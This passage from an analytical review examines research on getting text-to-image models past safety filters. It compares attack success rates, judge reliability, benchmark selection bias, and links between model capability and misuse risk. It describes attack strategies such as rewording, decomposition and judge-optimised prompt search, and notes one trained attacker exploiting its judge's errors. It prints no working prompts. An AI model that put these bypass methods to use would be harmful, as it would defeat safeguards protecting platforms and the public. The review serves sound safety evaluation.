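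The fifth step creates a selection effect. Suppose two models can each draw 60 out of 100 prompts, and whether one can draw a prompt is independent of whether the other can. If researchers keep only the 60 prompts that the first model can draw, it will score 100 percent on the new set, while the second will draw about 36 of them and score about 60 percent. The first model now looks much riskier, although the two are equally capable. In the same way, T2I-RiskyPrompt is biased towards finding risk in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and probably in models that resemble them.

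Zhang and colleagues' data fit this explanation. They generated one image per prompt from their set, T2I-RiskyPrompt, and from five earlier sets, using only the categories that the sets share. On all five earlier sets, the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky images more often than Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. On I2P, for example, the rates were 33.6 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 32.1 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 23.1 for FLUX. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had the lowest rate, at 69.0 percent, compared with 78.5 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 75.8 for FLUX.

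Selection may not be the only cause. The second step made the prompts clearer, and newer models are better at following clear descriptions, so their rates might have risen even without the fifth step. Testing all three models on the rewritten prompts before discarding any would separate the two effects. Until then, the set's comparison of older and newer models needs caution. The claim that the set contains the most effective prompts also needs caution, because the researchers had already removed the ones that didn't work.

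## How often do rewritten prompts succeed?

Published success rates for attacks on image models range from zero to more than 90 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in the filters, the subject of the prompts and the judge. When researchers add strict filters and have people check the images, the success rates of well-known attacks usually fall below 10 percent. A newer attack has done better against commercial systems. It got nude images from 3 to 13 percent of its prompts, and its rate of violations was far higher in some other categories.

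### Five attacks against the same two filters

Jin and colleagues tested five attacks on seven open generators, all starting from the same 400 prompts. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, and a small classifier called Multihead Detector checked the images. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the range of human-verified success rates across all seven generators. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

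| Attack | Passed both filters | Verified as harmful | Share of passed prompts that succeeded | Verified success rate, all generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 228 (57%) | 32 (8%) | 14% | 4.25–8.00% |
| SneakyPrompt | 28 (7%) | 27 (6.75%) | 96% | 6.25–8.25% |
| Perceptual substitution | 207 (51.75%) | 22 (5.5%) | 11% | 1.25–5.50% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 19 (4.75%) | 19 (4.75%) | 100% | 4.00–5.00% |
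| Ring-A-Bell | 2 (0.5%) | 0 | 0% | 0–0.50% |

DACA and SneakyPrompt succeeded about equally often on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gap was five prompts in 400, which could easily be chance. But they failed for different reasons. The filters stopped 93 percent of SneakyPrompt's prompts. It changes only a few words, so a prompt that gets through still describes much the same picture. DACA replaces the whole description with harmless-sounding parts. The filters accepted more than half of its prompts, but the pictures usually lacked whatever made the original request harmful.

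The length of DACA's rewrites may have contributed to its low success rate. Stable Diffusion 1.5 processes only about the first 77 tokens of a prompt, so it would drop the end of a long description. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because FLUX.1-dev accepts much longer prompts and DACA's verified success rate on that model was only 4.5 percent.

The image checker probably isn't the main reason for DACA's low success rate either. In a separate test by Jin and colleagues, Multihead Detector caught only 54 percent of harmful images. If it caught the same share here, DACA produced about 71 harmful images, and the 33 that the automatic judge counted were the ones the detector missed. Without an image checker, DACA would have succeeded about 18 percent of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the detector may do better or worse on images from disguised prompts.

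A more serious problem is that the published results do not show how often the original 400 prompts succeeded without rewriting. In another test, GPT-4o-mini caught an average of 83 percent of openly harmful prompts from the same eight categories. At that rate, about 67 of the 400 would have passed the prompt checker unchanged. If all 67 had produced harmful images and the image checker had missed 46 percent of them, the success rate would have been nearly 8 percent, about the same as for the best attacks. The real figure is probably lower, because the prompts that a filter misses tend to be milder. Still, some of the successes credited to rewriting may have happened without it.

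In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each harmful request, unchanged, to open language models 100 times. Half of the requests succeeded at least once, according to their stricter automatic judge. A study that gives rewritten prompts many tries therefore needs to give the original prompts just as many.

### Who tested the judges

Kharlapenko and colleagues, whose attack is called RISE, looked closely at how researchers decide that an image is a violation. They work for White Circle, a Paris startup that describes its product as a control layer for businesses that tests AI systems for jailbreaks and enforces guardrails. Its backers include leaders from OpenAI and DeepMind, according to *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026).

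The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that existing tests are unreliable and that its own finds more. It also has backers from the two organizations that made the three main systems it tested. An independent replication would be valuable, though neither fact makes the results wrong. The team is withholding its successful prompts and strategies, which is sensible for safety but makes the results harder to check. It plans to release the code and some of the judging criteria.

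The team compared judges' verdicts with its own hand labels for about 1,300 generated images. The annotators received little guidance and agreed only moderately, even on nudity, so some of a judge's apparent errors are on images that people also disagree about.

### How well automatic judges recognize violations

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge flags. For nudity on DALL·E 3, the team had 189 labelled images, of which 53 were explicit violations:

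- NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, flagged about 6 images and was right about 4 of them. Its precision was 67 percent and its recall 8 percent.
- InternVL2, a vision-language model, flagged about 120 and was right about 42. Its precision was 35 percent and its recall 79 percent.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with detailed written criteria, flagged about 55 and was right about 37. Its precision was 67 percent and its recall 70 percent.

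On these images, NudeNet would have counted about a ninth of the real number of violations, and InternVL2 more than twice the real number. Gemini's total would have been almost exactly right, but only because its false alarms and misses cancelled out. The following table gives precision and then recall for nudity on three commercial systems.

| Judge | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
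| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written criteria | 67% / 70% | 56% / 91% | 68% / 71% |
| InternVL2 | 35% / 79% | 29% / 95% | 33% / 95% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% / 11% | 28% / 77% | 63% / 57% |
| Q16 | 27% / 57% | 22% / 9% | 80% / 19% |
| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 17% / 5% | 71% / 24% |

NudeNet did much better on images from Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, with a precision of 88 percent and a recall of 55 percent. A likely reason is that strict services already block the images that are easy to recognize, leaving the violations that automatic detectors tend to miss. A detector that works well on images from an unprotected model can therefore be nearly useless on images from a well-protected one.

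These percentages wouldn't necessarily hold for other collections of images. The team chose many of the images by their Gemini scores and deliberately included a large number with high scores. Precision also depends on how common violations are. If a judge wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless images, most of its flags will be correct when half the images are violations, but most will be wrong when only 1 percent are.

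RISE could also learn to produce images that fool Gemini in particular, because it uses Gemini's scores to improve its attacks. The team therefore compared Gemini's verdicts on 582 images with those of six other models, which agreed with Gemini on 75 to 84 percent. Some newer models were unsuitable as judges. GPT-4.1 refused to rate 242 of the images, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was so strict that it recognized only 30 percent of the violations.

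### Earlier attacks on DALL·E 3

Kharlapenko and colleagues then retested earlier attacks under these stricter standards. Nearly all the tests on commercial systems used DALL·E 3, the oldest of the three main targets. They report trying only one earlier attack, DREAM, on GPT-Image-2 and none on Nano Banana 2. They had to reconstruct several methods without the original code or prompts.

The following table compares what each attack achieved by an easier standard with what remained under the stricter one.

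| Attack | Easier standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% on an open model | 0% on DALL·E 3 |
| Perceptual substitution | 96% on an open model | 0% on DALL·E 3 |
| MACPrompt | 92% on an open model | 0% on DALL·E 3 |
| RPG-RT | 17 of 33 starting prompts on DALL·E 3, judged by NudeNet | 3 images from 990 queries, judged by Gemini |
| FGPI | 55 of 75 prompts on a local system, judged by its own method | 5 of 75 prompts, judged by Gemini |

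The first three attacks worked about as well on open models as their inventors had reported, so the reconstructions were probably sound. On DALL·E 3, both the attacks' own judges and people rated them as failures, so a faulty judge can't explain the results. OpenAI may have improved its filters since the original studies. The team also had to replace the language model that wrote the perceptual substitutions, because the original now refuses to write them.

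RPG-RT is a better example of a judging error, because both judges rated the output of the same run. Its inventors had reported a success rate of 31.33 percent on DALL·E 3. In the new run, NudeNet counted 52 percent of the starting prompts as successes, while Gemini found violations in just 0.3 percent of queries. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the first counts prompts and the second counts images. The three images Gemini flagged came from at most three starting prompts, so the success rate per prompt by Gemini's judgment was at most 9 percent, which is still far below 52 percent.

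RPG-RT trains a language model to write prompts that its judge will count as successes. If the judge makes mistakes, the training can teach the model to exploit them. This helps explain how NudeNet could be right about two thirds of the images it flagged in the labelled sample, yet wrong about most of the images it counted as successes here. When the team replaced NudeNet with Gemini, a better judge, during training, RPG-RT's success rate on DALL·E 3 rose from 0.3 to 1.7 percent of images, which is still low.

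The filters also greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. The team ran FGPI and another trained attack on a local copy of FLUX.2, using OpenAI's moderation tool as a filter. With a permissive setting and Gemini as the judge during training, 8.3 percent of FGPI's images and 13 percent of the other attack's were violations. Under a strict setting with the same generator, both rates were zero.

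The claim that earlier methods fell from roughly 30 percent to near zero is therefore fair for RPG-RT, but the drop has several causes. The claim also omits the highest published figure, the 85.71 percent that the FGPI paper reported on DALL·E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues could test only their own reconstruction of FGPI on the local system. According to Gemini, 0.8 percent of DREAM's released prompts got past DALL·E 3 and none got past GPT-Image-2.

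### What RISE achieved

RISE uses a language model to develop general approaches to writing prompts, tests them on the target and keeps those that work best. The team first used 2,500 queries on each main target to find good approaches, then up to 1,500 more on the best five. The table shows the second-stage results for nudity, where a prompt succeeds if at least one of three images is a violation.

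| System | Successes according to Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2, default moderation | 5.06% | 3.27% |

In the first stage, people confirmed successes for only 1.5 to 5.7 percent of prompts. The higher rates apply to an attacker who has already made thousands of attempts and is reusing what worked. Someone trying a few rewrites by hand would presumably do worse, and a service that suspends accounts after repeated violations might end the search early. Leonardo.ai was much less resistant, with a confirmed success rate of 40.1 percent in the first stage alone.

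The confirmed rates may also be too low, since they leave out violations that Gemini missed. Gemini missed 30 percent of the violations in the labelled sample from DALL·E 3.

The team's headline figure of "up to 13%" covers only nudity. The rates were often much higher in the other four categories:

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
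| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People checked every apparent success only for the 0.9 percent figure. The team estimated the other figures by multiplying the share of prompts that Gemini classified as successes by Gemini's precision in a labelled sample. For self-injury on Nano Banana 2, for example, Gemini classified 50.5 percent of prompts as successes with 93 percent precision, which gives an estimate of 47 percent.

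These estimates vary in quality. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, Gemini's precision was only 38 percent, so most of the apparent successes were probably false alarms. For hate and suicide on the two newer systems, only one person labelled the sample. The team used a different language model for self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3, so the low figures there don't show that DALL·E 3 is safer than its successors.

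GPT-Image-2 had the lowest attack success rate for nudity but an estimated 31 percent for hate. Whether a picture is hateful often depends on context, so hate is harder to filter. A single success rate for a whole system can hide this difference. OpenAI has since released newer versions, and these results don't show how well those would resist RISE.

### One attack, three judges

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, provide a particularly clear example of how much a result can depend on the judge. They compared their own attack, AdvPIE, with three earlier ones. All four look for prompts that seem harmless but produce harmful images. An attempt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation tool accepted the prompt and the judge flagged at least one of three images. These are the success rates on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large:

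| Attack | Gemma 3 as judge | LLaVA Guard as judge | Google SafeSearch as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groot | 22.24% | 17.71% | 0.47% |
| ART | 45.08% | 34.42% | 1.58% |
| FLIRT | 50.06% | 43.36% | 1.31% |
| AdvPIE | 57.83% | 45.41% | 1.70% |

ART's success rate is 45, 34 or 1.6 percent, depending on the judge. The ranking also changes slightly, with FLIRT ahead of ART according to the first two judges but behind it according to the third, SafeSearch.

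Ma and colleagues attribute SafeSearch's low figures partly to its narrow scope, since it mainly checks for adult content and violence, while the test had 11 categories, including political content, spam and public health. SafeSearch must also have a much higher threshold for what counts as a violation, because its figures were far lower than Gemma's even in those two categories. On a commercial version of Stable Diffusion, Gemma classified 47 percent of ART's attempts in the violence category as successes, while SafeSearch classified none as successes. For sexual content, the figures were 31.5 percent for Gemma and 1.62 percent for SafeSearch.

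Gemma may overestimate AdvPIE's success rate, because the attack uses the same model to improve its prompts. LLaVA Guard, which the attack does not use, also gave AdvPIE the highest success rate on this generator, though the rate was lower than Gemma's.

Three trained annotators then examined 220 prompt-image pairs for each attack and generator. They judged whether the prompt looked harmless and whether the image was harmful. For AdvPIE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, at least one annotator saw a success in 36.5 percent of the pairs, a majority did in 12 percent, and all three did in 3 percent. These rates aren't directly comparable with the automatic ones, which allow three images per prompt. But the success rate clearly depends on how many annotators must agree, so a rate based on human judgment is hard to interpret without that number.

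Judging whether an attack succeeded is harder with image models because a picture can be ambiguous, but the problem also occurs with text. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96 percent success rate for attacks in less widely used languages when they searched the replies for keywords, but only 2.7 percent when a language model assessed the replies.

### The case for higher success rates

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* reports success rates of up to 74.47 percent with prompts that anyone could write by hand. If ordinary users can succeed this often, RISE's results make image models look much safer than they are. The headline figure comes from one of the study's two tests, which used an old open model.

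| | Low-effort attacks, open model | Low-effort attacks, commercial systems | RISE, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 | Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen | DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 |
| Judge | Q16 for the highest figure | Not clearly stated | Gemini, then people |
| Counting rule | Any of four images | 150 attempts per attack and system | Any of three images |
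| Success rate | Up to 74.47% | 49–74% | 3–13% |

The counting rule explains only a small part of the difference from RISE, because RISE allows three images per prompt, nearly as many as the four allowed here. With only one image per prompt, the success rate falls from 74.47 percent to 54.95 percent.

The target and the judge matter much more. The same study reports a success rate of 78.38 percent for MMA-Diffusion as judged by Q16, or 58.36 percent with a single image. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, had people check the results, and measured 4.75 percent for the same attack. The two teams used different starting prompts, but much of the difference must come from the filters, since GPT-4o-mini detects nearly all of MMA-Diffusion's prompts.

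Q16's reliability is also doubtful. It looks for inappropriate images in general, and in tests by Kharlapenko and colleagues, only 27 percent of the DALL·E 3 images it flagged for nudity were explicit violations. That percentage can't simply be applied to Stable Diffusion, where violations are probably more common. But other classifiers produced similar results for the best low-effort attack, between 66.89 and 73.55 percent, so the high figure isn't due to Q16 alone.

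The rates on commercial systems are the stronger challenge to RISE, because those systems have their own safeguards. All five types of attack succeeded in about half of attempts or more on all four systems. The study doesn't explain clearly who or what judged these images, beyond saying that its evaluation relies on existing safety checkers and "qualitative inspection". It also doesn't give versions for Gemini, Sora or Grok, or say whether the researchers had already tried some of the prompts and kept the ones that worked.

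The numbers also show signs of carelessness. For four of the five attacks on the open model, the published average is 3 to 10 percentage points lower than the actual average of the three results beside it. These errors make the attacks look weaker, so they don't suggest exaggeration, but they reduce confidence in the figures.

The definition of a violation may explain more of the gap. The most successful attack in the study produces pictures of permitted things that look like prohibited ones, as in the earlier example of mashed potato in an ice cream cone. Kharlapenko and colleagues counted only explicit violations, so they might have classified many such pictures as borderline.

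High success rates on commercial systems are still plausible. Human reviewers confirmed a 40.1 percent success rate for RISE on Leonardo.ai, and the estimated rates for hate exceed 30 percent on two of OpenAI's models. Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *TYPO* more than 90 percent success in most settings on GPT-Image-2 and three other commercial models, but they tested harmful text written inside the picture and used a vision-language model as the judge.

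## Does better language understanding make an image model easier to misuse?

Better language understanding should help an image model follow requests for prohibited pictures as well as harmless ones. Several studies report that more capable image models produce more unsafe images, at least when nobody filters the prompts or the results. But it is hard to tell how much of the extra risk comes from language understanding, because models that understand language better usually also draw better pictures, and they differ in their training data and safety training. The one experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of language understanding found that it was small.

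### Seven models with the filters off

The most direct evidence comes from *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, which compares two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster version, Turbo, with five open multimodal language models (Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U). The researchers turned off all external safeguards and gave each model 1,184 prompts intended to produce unsafe images. Each model made ten images per prompt, 82,880 in total. A model's unsafe score is the share of its images that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

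The gap was especially clear on 30 long prompts, which the researchers wrote by adding detail to short, openly explicit ones. The diffusion models scored 0.20 and 0.28, while the multimodal models scored between 0.30 (TokenFlow) and 0.61 (Janus Pro). Because these prompts name their subject openly, they mostly test whether a model can parse a long description and provide little evidence about whether it can infer an unnamed subject.

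The researchers also repeated the analysis in two ways. They added an image checker, and they separately replaced the judge with another classifier. The second judge is less reliable, since it agreed with people on 73.5 percent of a sample of images, compared with 89.2 percent for OpenAI's tool. These are the unsafe scores on the long prompts:

| Model | With an image checker | With the second judge, no checker |
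|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.190 | 0.383 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.150 | 0.337 |
| Bagel | 0.327 | 0.613 |
| Janus | 0.373 | 0.313 |
| Janus Pro | 0.443 | 0.657 |
| TokenFlow | 0.300 | 0.397 |
| VILA-U | 0.460 | 0.443 |

With the image checker, all five multimodal models still scored higher than both diffusion models. With the second judge, Janus scored lower than both diffusion models. On the short versions of these prompts, the second judge scored FLUX.1-schnell, another diffusion model, at 0.49, higher than Janus at 0.39 and TokenFlow at 0.40. So the multimodal models were usually, but not always, less safe, and the result for a single model can depend on the judge.

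Translating the long prompts into Chinese produced a sharper contrast. Both diffusion models scored zero because they drew garbled or unrelated pictures, while Janus scored 0.18 and VILA-U 0.24. Comprehension clearly affects what a model can be used for in this test, but failing on Chinese prompts offers little protection because a user can translate them into English first. Chinese prompts are a bigger worry when the generator understands them and the filter doesn't.

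In one of the study's examples, which involves inference, the prompt was a crude expression for a squalid place. The diffusion models illustrated individual words from it, whereas Janus and VILA-U drew filthy, run-down surroundings. A picture of a squalid room isn't dangerous, but a model that can interpret this expression can presumably interpret a harmful one too.

The researchers also tested whether multimodal models make a prompt worse by embellishing it before generating an image. They asked three of the models to rephrase the long prompts and scored the results for toxicity. The average score fell from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247, and Janus Pro, which had the highest unsafe score, produced the least toxic text. These results count against the embellishment explanation, although a model may process a prompt differently when it generates an image.

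Better comprehension may also make fake pictures more convincing. The researchers trained a detector of AI-generated images on the output of all seven models, then tested it on pictures made from increasingly detailed harmless prompts. As the prompts became more detailed, the share of fakes the detector caught fell from 93.4 to 79.9 percent for TokenFlow but stayed near 99.7 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The multimodal models apparently used the extra detail to make more realistic scenes.

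### How garbled images lower the unsafe score

Some of the difference between the two groups comes from damaged images, not from how readily the models draw prohibited things. The diffusion models often produced damaged images, which showed either meaningless patches or the prompt's words. OpenAI's tool classified 99.4 percent of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe.

To test whether unsafe words caused the damage, the researchers took 50 prompts from the message board 4chan and replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, keeping the rest of each sentence. A sexual remark became one about a hug, for example. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images 80 percent of the time with the original prompts and 75.5 percent with the harmless ones. Turbo's rates were 66 and 66.5 percent, and no multimodal model exceeded 5.5 percent with either set. Unsafe words probably did not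 cause most of the damage in the diffusion models, because replacing them changed the rates little.

This matters because a damaged image counts as a safe one. If the judge classifies all damaged images as safe, then:

observed unsafe rate = (1 − damaged share) × unsafe share of intact images

Suppose two models each show a banned lighthouse in half of their intact images. The first model damages 70 percent of its images, so its observed rate of lighthouses is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15 percent. The second damages 4 percent, so its observed rate is 0.96 × 0.50, or 48 percent. The second model looks more than three times as unsafe, although the two differ only in how often they produce an intact image.

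Applying the formula to the published results gives a rough idea of how much damaged images affect the scores. On the 4chan prompts with an image checker, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored only 0.027, which becomes about 0.14 when divided by its share of intact images, 0.20. Four of the five multimodal models come to between 0.10 and 0.15 after the same correction, so the gap between them and Large disappears. Turbo rises only from 0.014 to 0.04 and remains below them. With the second judge and no checker, the pattern reverses, with Turbo at 0.22, higher than the same four models, and Large at 0.06. VILA-U has the highest score in both cases.

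These corrections are crude because the damage rates come from 50 prompts that the researchers chose for their varied and complex language, while the scores come from all 500 prompts in the set. The study gives no damage rates for the long prompts, where the main gap appears, so nobody can correct that result the same way.

The researchers conclude that the multimodal models score worse because they understand more, not because their safety training is weaker. A garbled image is useless to a user who wants a prohibited picture, so poor understanding offers some protection. That protection is fragile, because a clearer prompt may be enough to get a usable image, and a service that rewrites prompts to improve its images would clarify the prompt automatically.

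Poor comprehension also may not have caused the damage. A casual remark about a hug isn't hard to understand, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 does reasonably well on much more complicated tests of composition. The problem may instead be the style of the prompts. Zeng and colleagues found that a model trained only on long captions failed many short prompts that it could follow once they were repeated or expanded. A model trained on descriptions of pictures might similarly respond to a message-board comment by drawing its text. Giving Stable Diffusion the same scenes written as ordinary captions would show whether the problem was comprehension or style.

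### Risk and capability across eight models

Zhang and colleagues used their T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark to compare a wider range of open models. They ordered eight models by general ability, using a ranking from the developers of HiDream, one of the eight. Each model generated two images per prompt, and a prompt counted as risky if at least one image showed the intended content. The table lists the models from weakest to strongest.

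| Model | Average risk | Explicit sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0% | 97.6% |
| PixArt-alpha | 77.4% | 20.8% |
| SDXL | 82.0% | 70.7% |
| FLUX | 88.9% | 95.5% |
| CogView4 | 88.1% | 76.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3% | 83.4% |
| Janus Pro | 88.8% | 97.4% |
| HiDream | 90.3% | 78.1% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The formula is:

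ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, ranks lowest in ability (1) and second lowest in risk (2), so its d is −1. The squared differences for all eight models add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/504, or about 0.81. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur about 2 percent of the time.

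Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models can draw more complicated risky scenes because they follow instructions better. A picture of a theft has to show who is doing what to whom, and a picture of a logo often needs readable text. For theft, 72.7 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's results were risky, compared with 95.5 percent of HiDream's. For drug crimes, the rank correlation between ability and risk is about 0.90. These results fit the idea that better parsing raises risk, but the correlation is only about 0.31 for political metaphors, where one might expect interpretation to matter most.

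Explicit sexual content doesn't fit the pattern, with a correlation of about 0.10. The weakest model produced it most often, and PixArt-alpha produced it for only a fifth of the prompts. PixArt-alpha could draw other risky subjects, with rates above 90 percent for both weapons and blood. Because its pictures were much tamer than the prompts, Zhang and colleagues think its developers probably built in a restriction on sexual content. They saw signs of something similar in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. A developer's decision to restrict one subject can evidently outweigh any effect of capability.

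Another concern is that the benchmark's selection effect favours Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Those two models alone don't explain the correlation, which rises to 0.94 without them. But other recent models may have benefited too, and on earlier sets of prompts Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the riskiest of the three.

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, also found that the share of unsafe images rose, by about 6 percentage points a year. The rank correlation with release date was 0.58. Images of nudity stayed flat while images of self-harm rose, which the researchers link to developers removing sexual pictures from their training data and paying less attention to other subjects. They also note that better and more realistic pictures can raise the measured rate by themselves.

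Lee and colleagues asked whether better multimodal models are safer and reported a correlation of 0.53 between attack success on image tasks and scores on GenEval, a test of composition. The figure appears to rest on four models. Their published scores give a correlation of about 0.53 for text-to-image requests alone, but about −0.28 when each model's results are averaged over all the image tasks it supports. With only four models, neither correlation is strong evidence of a link between ability and risk. The team also compared two versions of one model and found that the newer Show-o2 produced harmful images for 65.8 percent of text-to-image requests, up from 60.6 percent for the original Show-o. The increase is modest, and the two versions differ in many ways, including their underlying language model.

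Among newer commercial systems, those that match harmful prompts more closely also seem to realize the harmful purpose more fully. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 such systems 669 requests for images that could help someone carry out or promote something harmful. Legible text makes this further kind of misuse possible, because an image can now be a forged record, a fake website or a set of dangerous instructions. Three language models scored how well each image matched the prompt and, separately, how fully it realized the harmful purpose. Across the 11 systems, the average scores had a rank correlation of 0.96.

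Both scores come from the same images and the same harmful prompts, so a high correlation is nearly guaranteed. If a prompt describes a banned lighthouse, judging whether the image matches the prompt is almost the same as judging whether it shows a lighthouse. Measuring ability on harmless prompts would avoid this problem. The correlation still has exceptions. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite matched the prompts very slightly better than the older Seedream 4.5 (4.09 compared with 4.06 out of 5) but scored lower for harm (4.37 compared with 4.56).

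### Hints and symbols in 2024

Inference should matter when a prompt leaves its subject unstated, but none of these comparisons focuses on such prompts. *Position* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImplicitBench to test this, with more than 2,000 implicit prompts covering harmless symbols, celebrities and unsafe content. The six models it tested are now old, but the study is still useful because it measured both inference and safety on all of them.

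The harmless part has over 200 prompts for landmarks, food, clothing, festivals, logos and similar subjects. GPT-4 wrote them by describing each subject without naming it. The prompt for the Eiffel Tower begins "Located in France, an iconic iron lattice tower". GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could view images, then judged whether the right subject appeared, and people also checked the results. For the unsafe part, the researchers collected real users' prompts from Lexica and removed any that contained a word from a list of explicit terms. Two classifiers judged the images.

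| System | Harmless symbols drawn correctly | Unsafe images on implicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 81.56% | 33.38% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 83.33% | 30.05% |
| SDXL | 83.54% | 30.53% |
| DALL·E 2 | 83.65% | 13.27% |
| Midjourney | 84.90% | 27.37% |
| DALL·E 3 | 89.03% | 17.75% |

Even Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew more than four out of five symbols correctly, although its CLIP encoder is poor at capturing how words relate to each other. Many of the hints were probably easy, since an iron lattice tower in France, for example, suggests the Eiffel Tower. Logos were harder, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 36 percent of them correctly, compared with 61 percent for DALL·E 3. Yang and colleagues suggest that DALL·E 3 did best overall because it works with GPT-4, which has more knowledge of the world.

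The systems that were better at inferring harmless subjects were generally safer. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.77, whereas we would expect a positive correlation if inference were the main source of risk. This is probably because the commercial systems had filters and the open ones were easier to use without them. Comparing systems from the same developer removes some of the difference in filtering but gives mixed results. DALL·E 3 was better at inference than DALL·E 2 but produced unsafe images more often. SDXL was slightly better at inference than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and produced unsafe images slightly less often, a drop that Yang and colleagues attribute to cleaner training data.

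The celebrity prompts show the effect of a developer's choices more clearly. The researchers had GPT-4 describe about 300 well-known people without naming them, then used face recognition to check the pictures. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reproduced the right person more often than either version of DALL·E, so DALL·E 3 wasn't the easiest to misuse for celebrities, even though it was the best at inferring harmless symbols. OpenAI's systems often drew an invented person who fitted part of the description, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the company's stricter privacy policy.

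Midjourney's results are a reason to be careful with the study's conclusions. The introduction describes Midjourney as safer than the DALL·E systems because it detects subtler hints, but the published percentages show that it produced unsafe images considerably more often than either. The unsafe prompts also came from the same website as I2P and share its weakness, which is that a prompt without explicit words doesn't necessarily imply anything prohibited.

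### What else changes when a model improves

Comparisons between finished models can't separate the effect of language understanding from the effects of everything else developers changed. Friedrich and colleagues came closer by training the same image generator repeatedly and changing one thing at a time. They tested each version with 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 meant to elicit unsafe images. In one set of runs, they changed only the text encoder. The table shows the percentage of unsafe images before and after several changes, starting with the encoder. Where the first column doesn't mention unsafe pictures, the initial training data contained none that their main classifier had flagged.

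| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP replaced by T5Gemma, which comes from a language model | 14.7% | 16.6% |
| CLIP replaced by a version trained to unlearn unsafe concepts | 14.7% | 9.6% |
| Unsafe pictures raised from 0 to 1.2 percent of the training data | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| Unsafe pictures raised from 0 to 9.6 percent of the training data | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| Generator made three times larger | 16.6% | 16.3% |
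| Further training on about 3,000 attractive, safe pictures | 16.6% | 25.3% |

Replacing CLIP with T5Gemma raised the unsafe rate by about 2 percentage points, and the increase was about the same when 1.2 percent of the training pictures were unsafe. The difference is probably real, because retraining several of the T5Gemma models from a different random starting point changed their rates by at most 0.4 points. But it is smaller than the effect of a few unsafe training pictures, and much smaller than that of the extra training on attractive pictures. The researchers suspect that this extra training made the model more capable and its images more realistic, which would raise the unsafe rate without any improvement in language understanding.

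The encoder experiment probably doesn't capture the full effect of comprehension. Ordinary measures of image quality differed only slightly between the encoders, so changing the encoder may not have made the model much better at following difficult prompts. Spingarn and colleagues found that an image generator can also work out some of the relationships between words, but the experiment kept the same generator. A multimodal language model that reasons about a riddle before drawing might gain much more than a generator with a new encoder.

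Another result from the same study supports the idea that combining concepts creates risk. The researchers removed every training picture that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe, but the resulting model still produced unsafe images for 13.6 percent of the prompts. They suggest that the model had learned to assemble unsafe scenes from individually safe parts. Decomposition attacks depend on the same ability. Developers can't simply remove it, because the model also needs it for harmless prompts, such as a red lighthouse next to a white boat.

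Safeguards can hide any effect that language understanding has on misuse. In Lee and colleagues' tests of text-to-image requests, GPT-5 produced harmful images 26.4 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 44.0 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for the open model Qwen-Image. The two commercial systems refused some requests outright, so their lower rates don't mean that they understood less. The tests with filters described earlier also showed no clear trend from older to newer generators.

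### How an experiment could isolate comprehension

A better experiment would train several versions of one image generator on the same captioned pictures, changing only the text encoder. The encoders could be small and large language models from the same family. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers would then use harmless riddles to confirm that the versions differ in comprehension, and plain prompts to check that they draw equally well and produce equally few damaged images.

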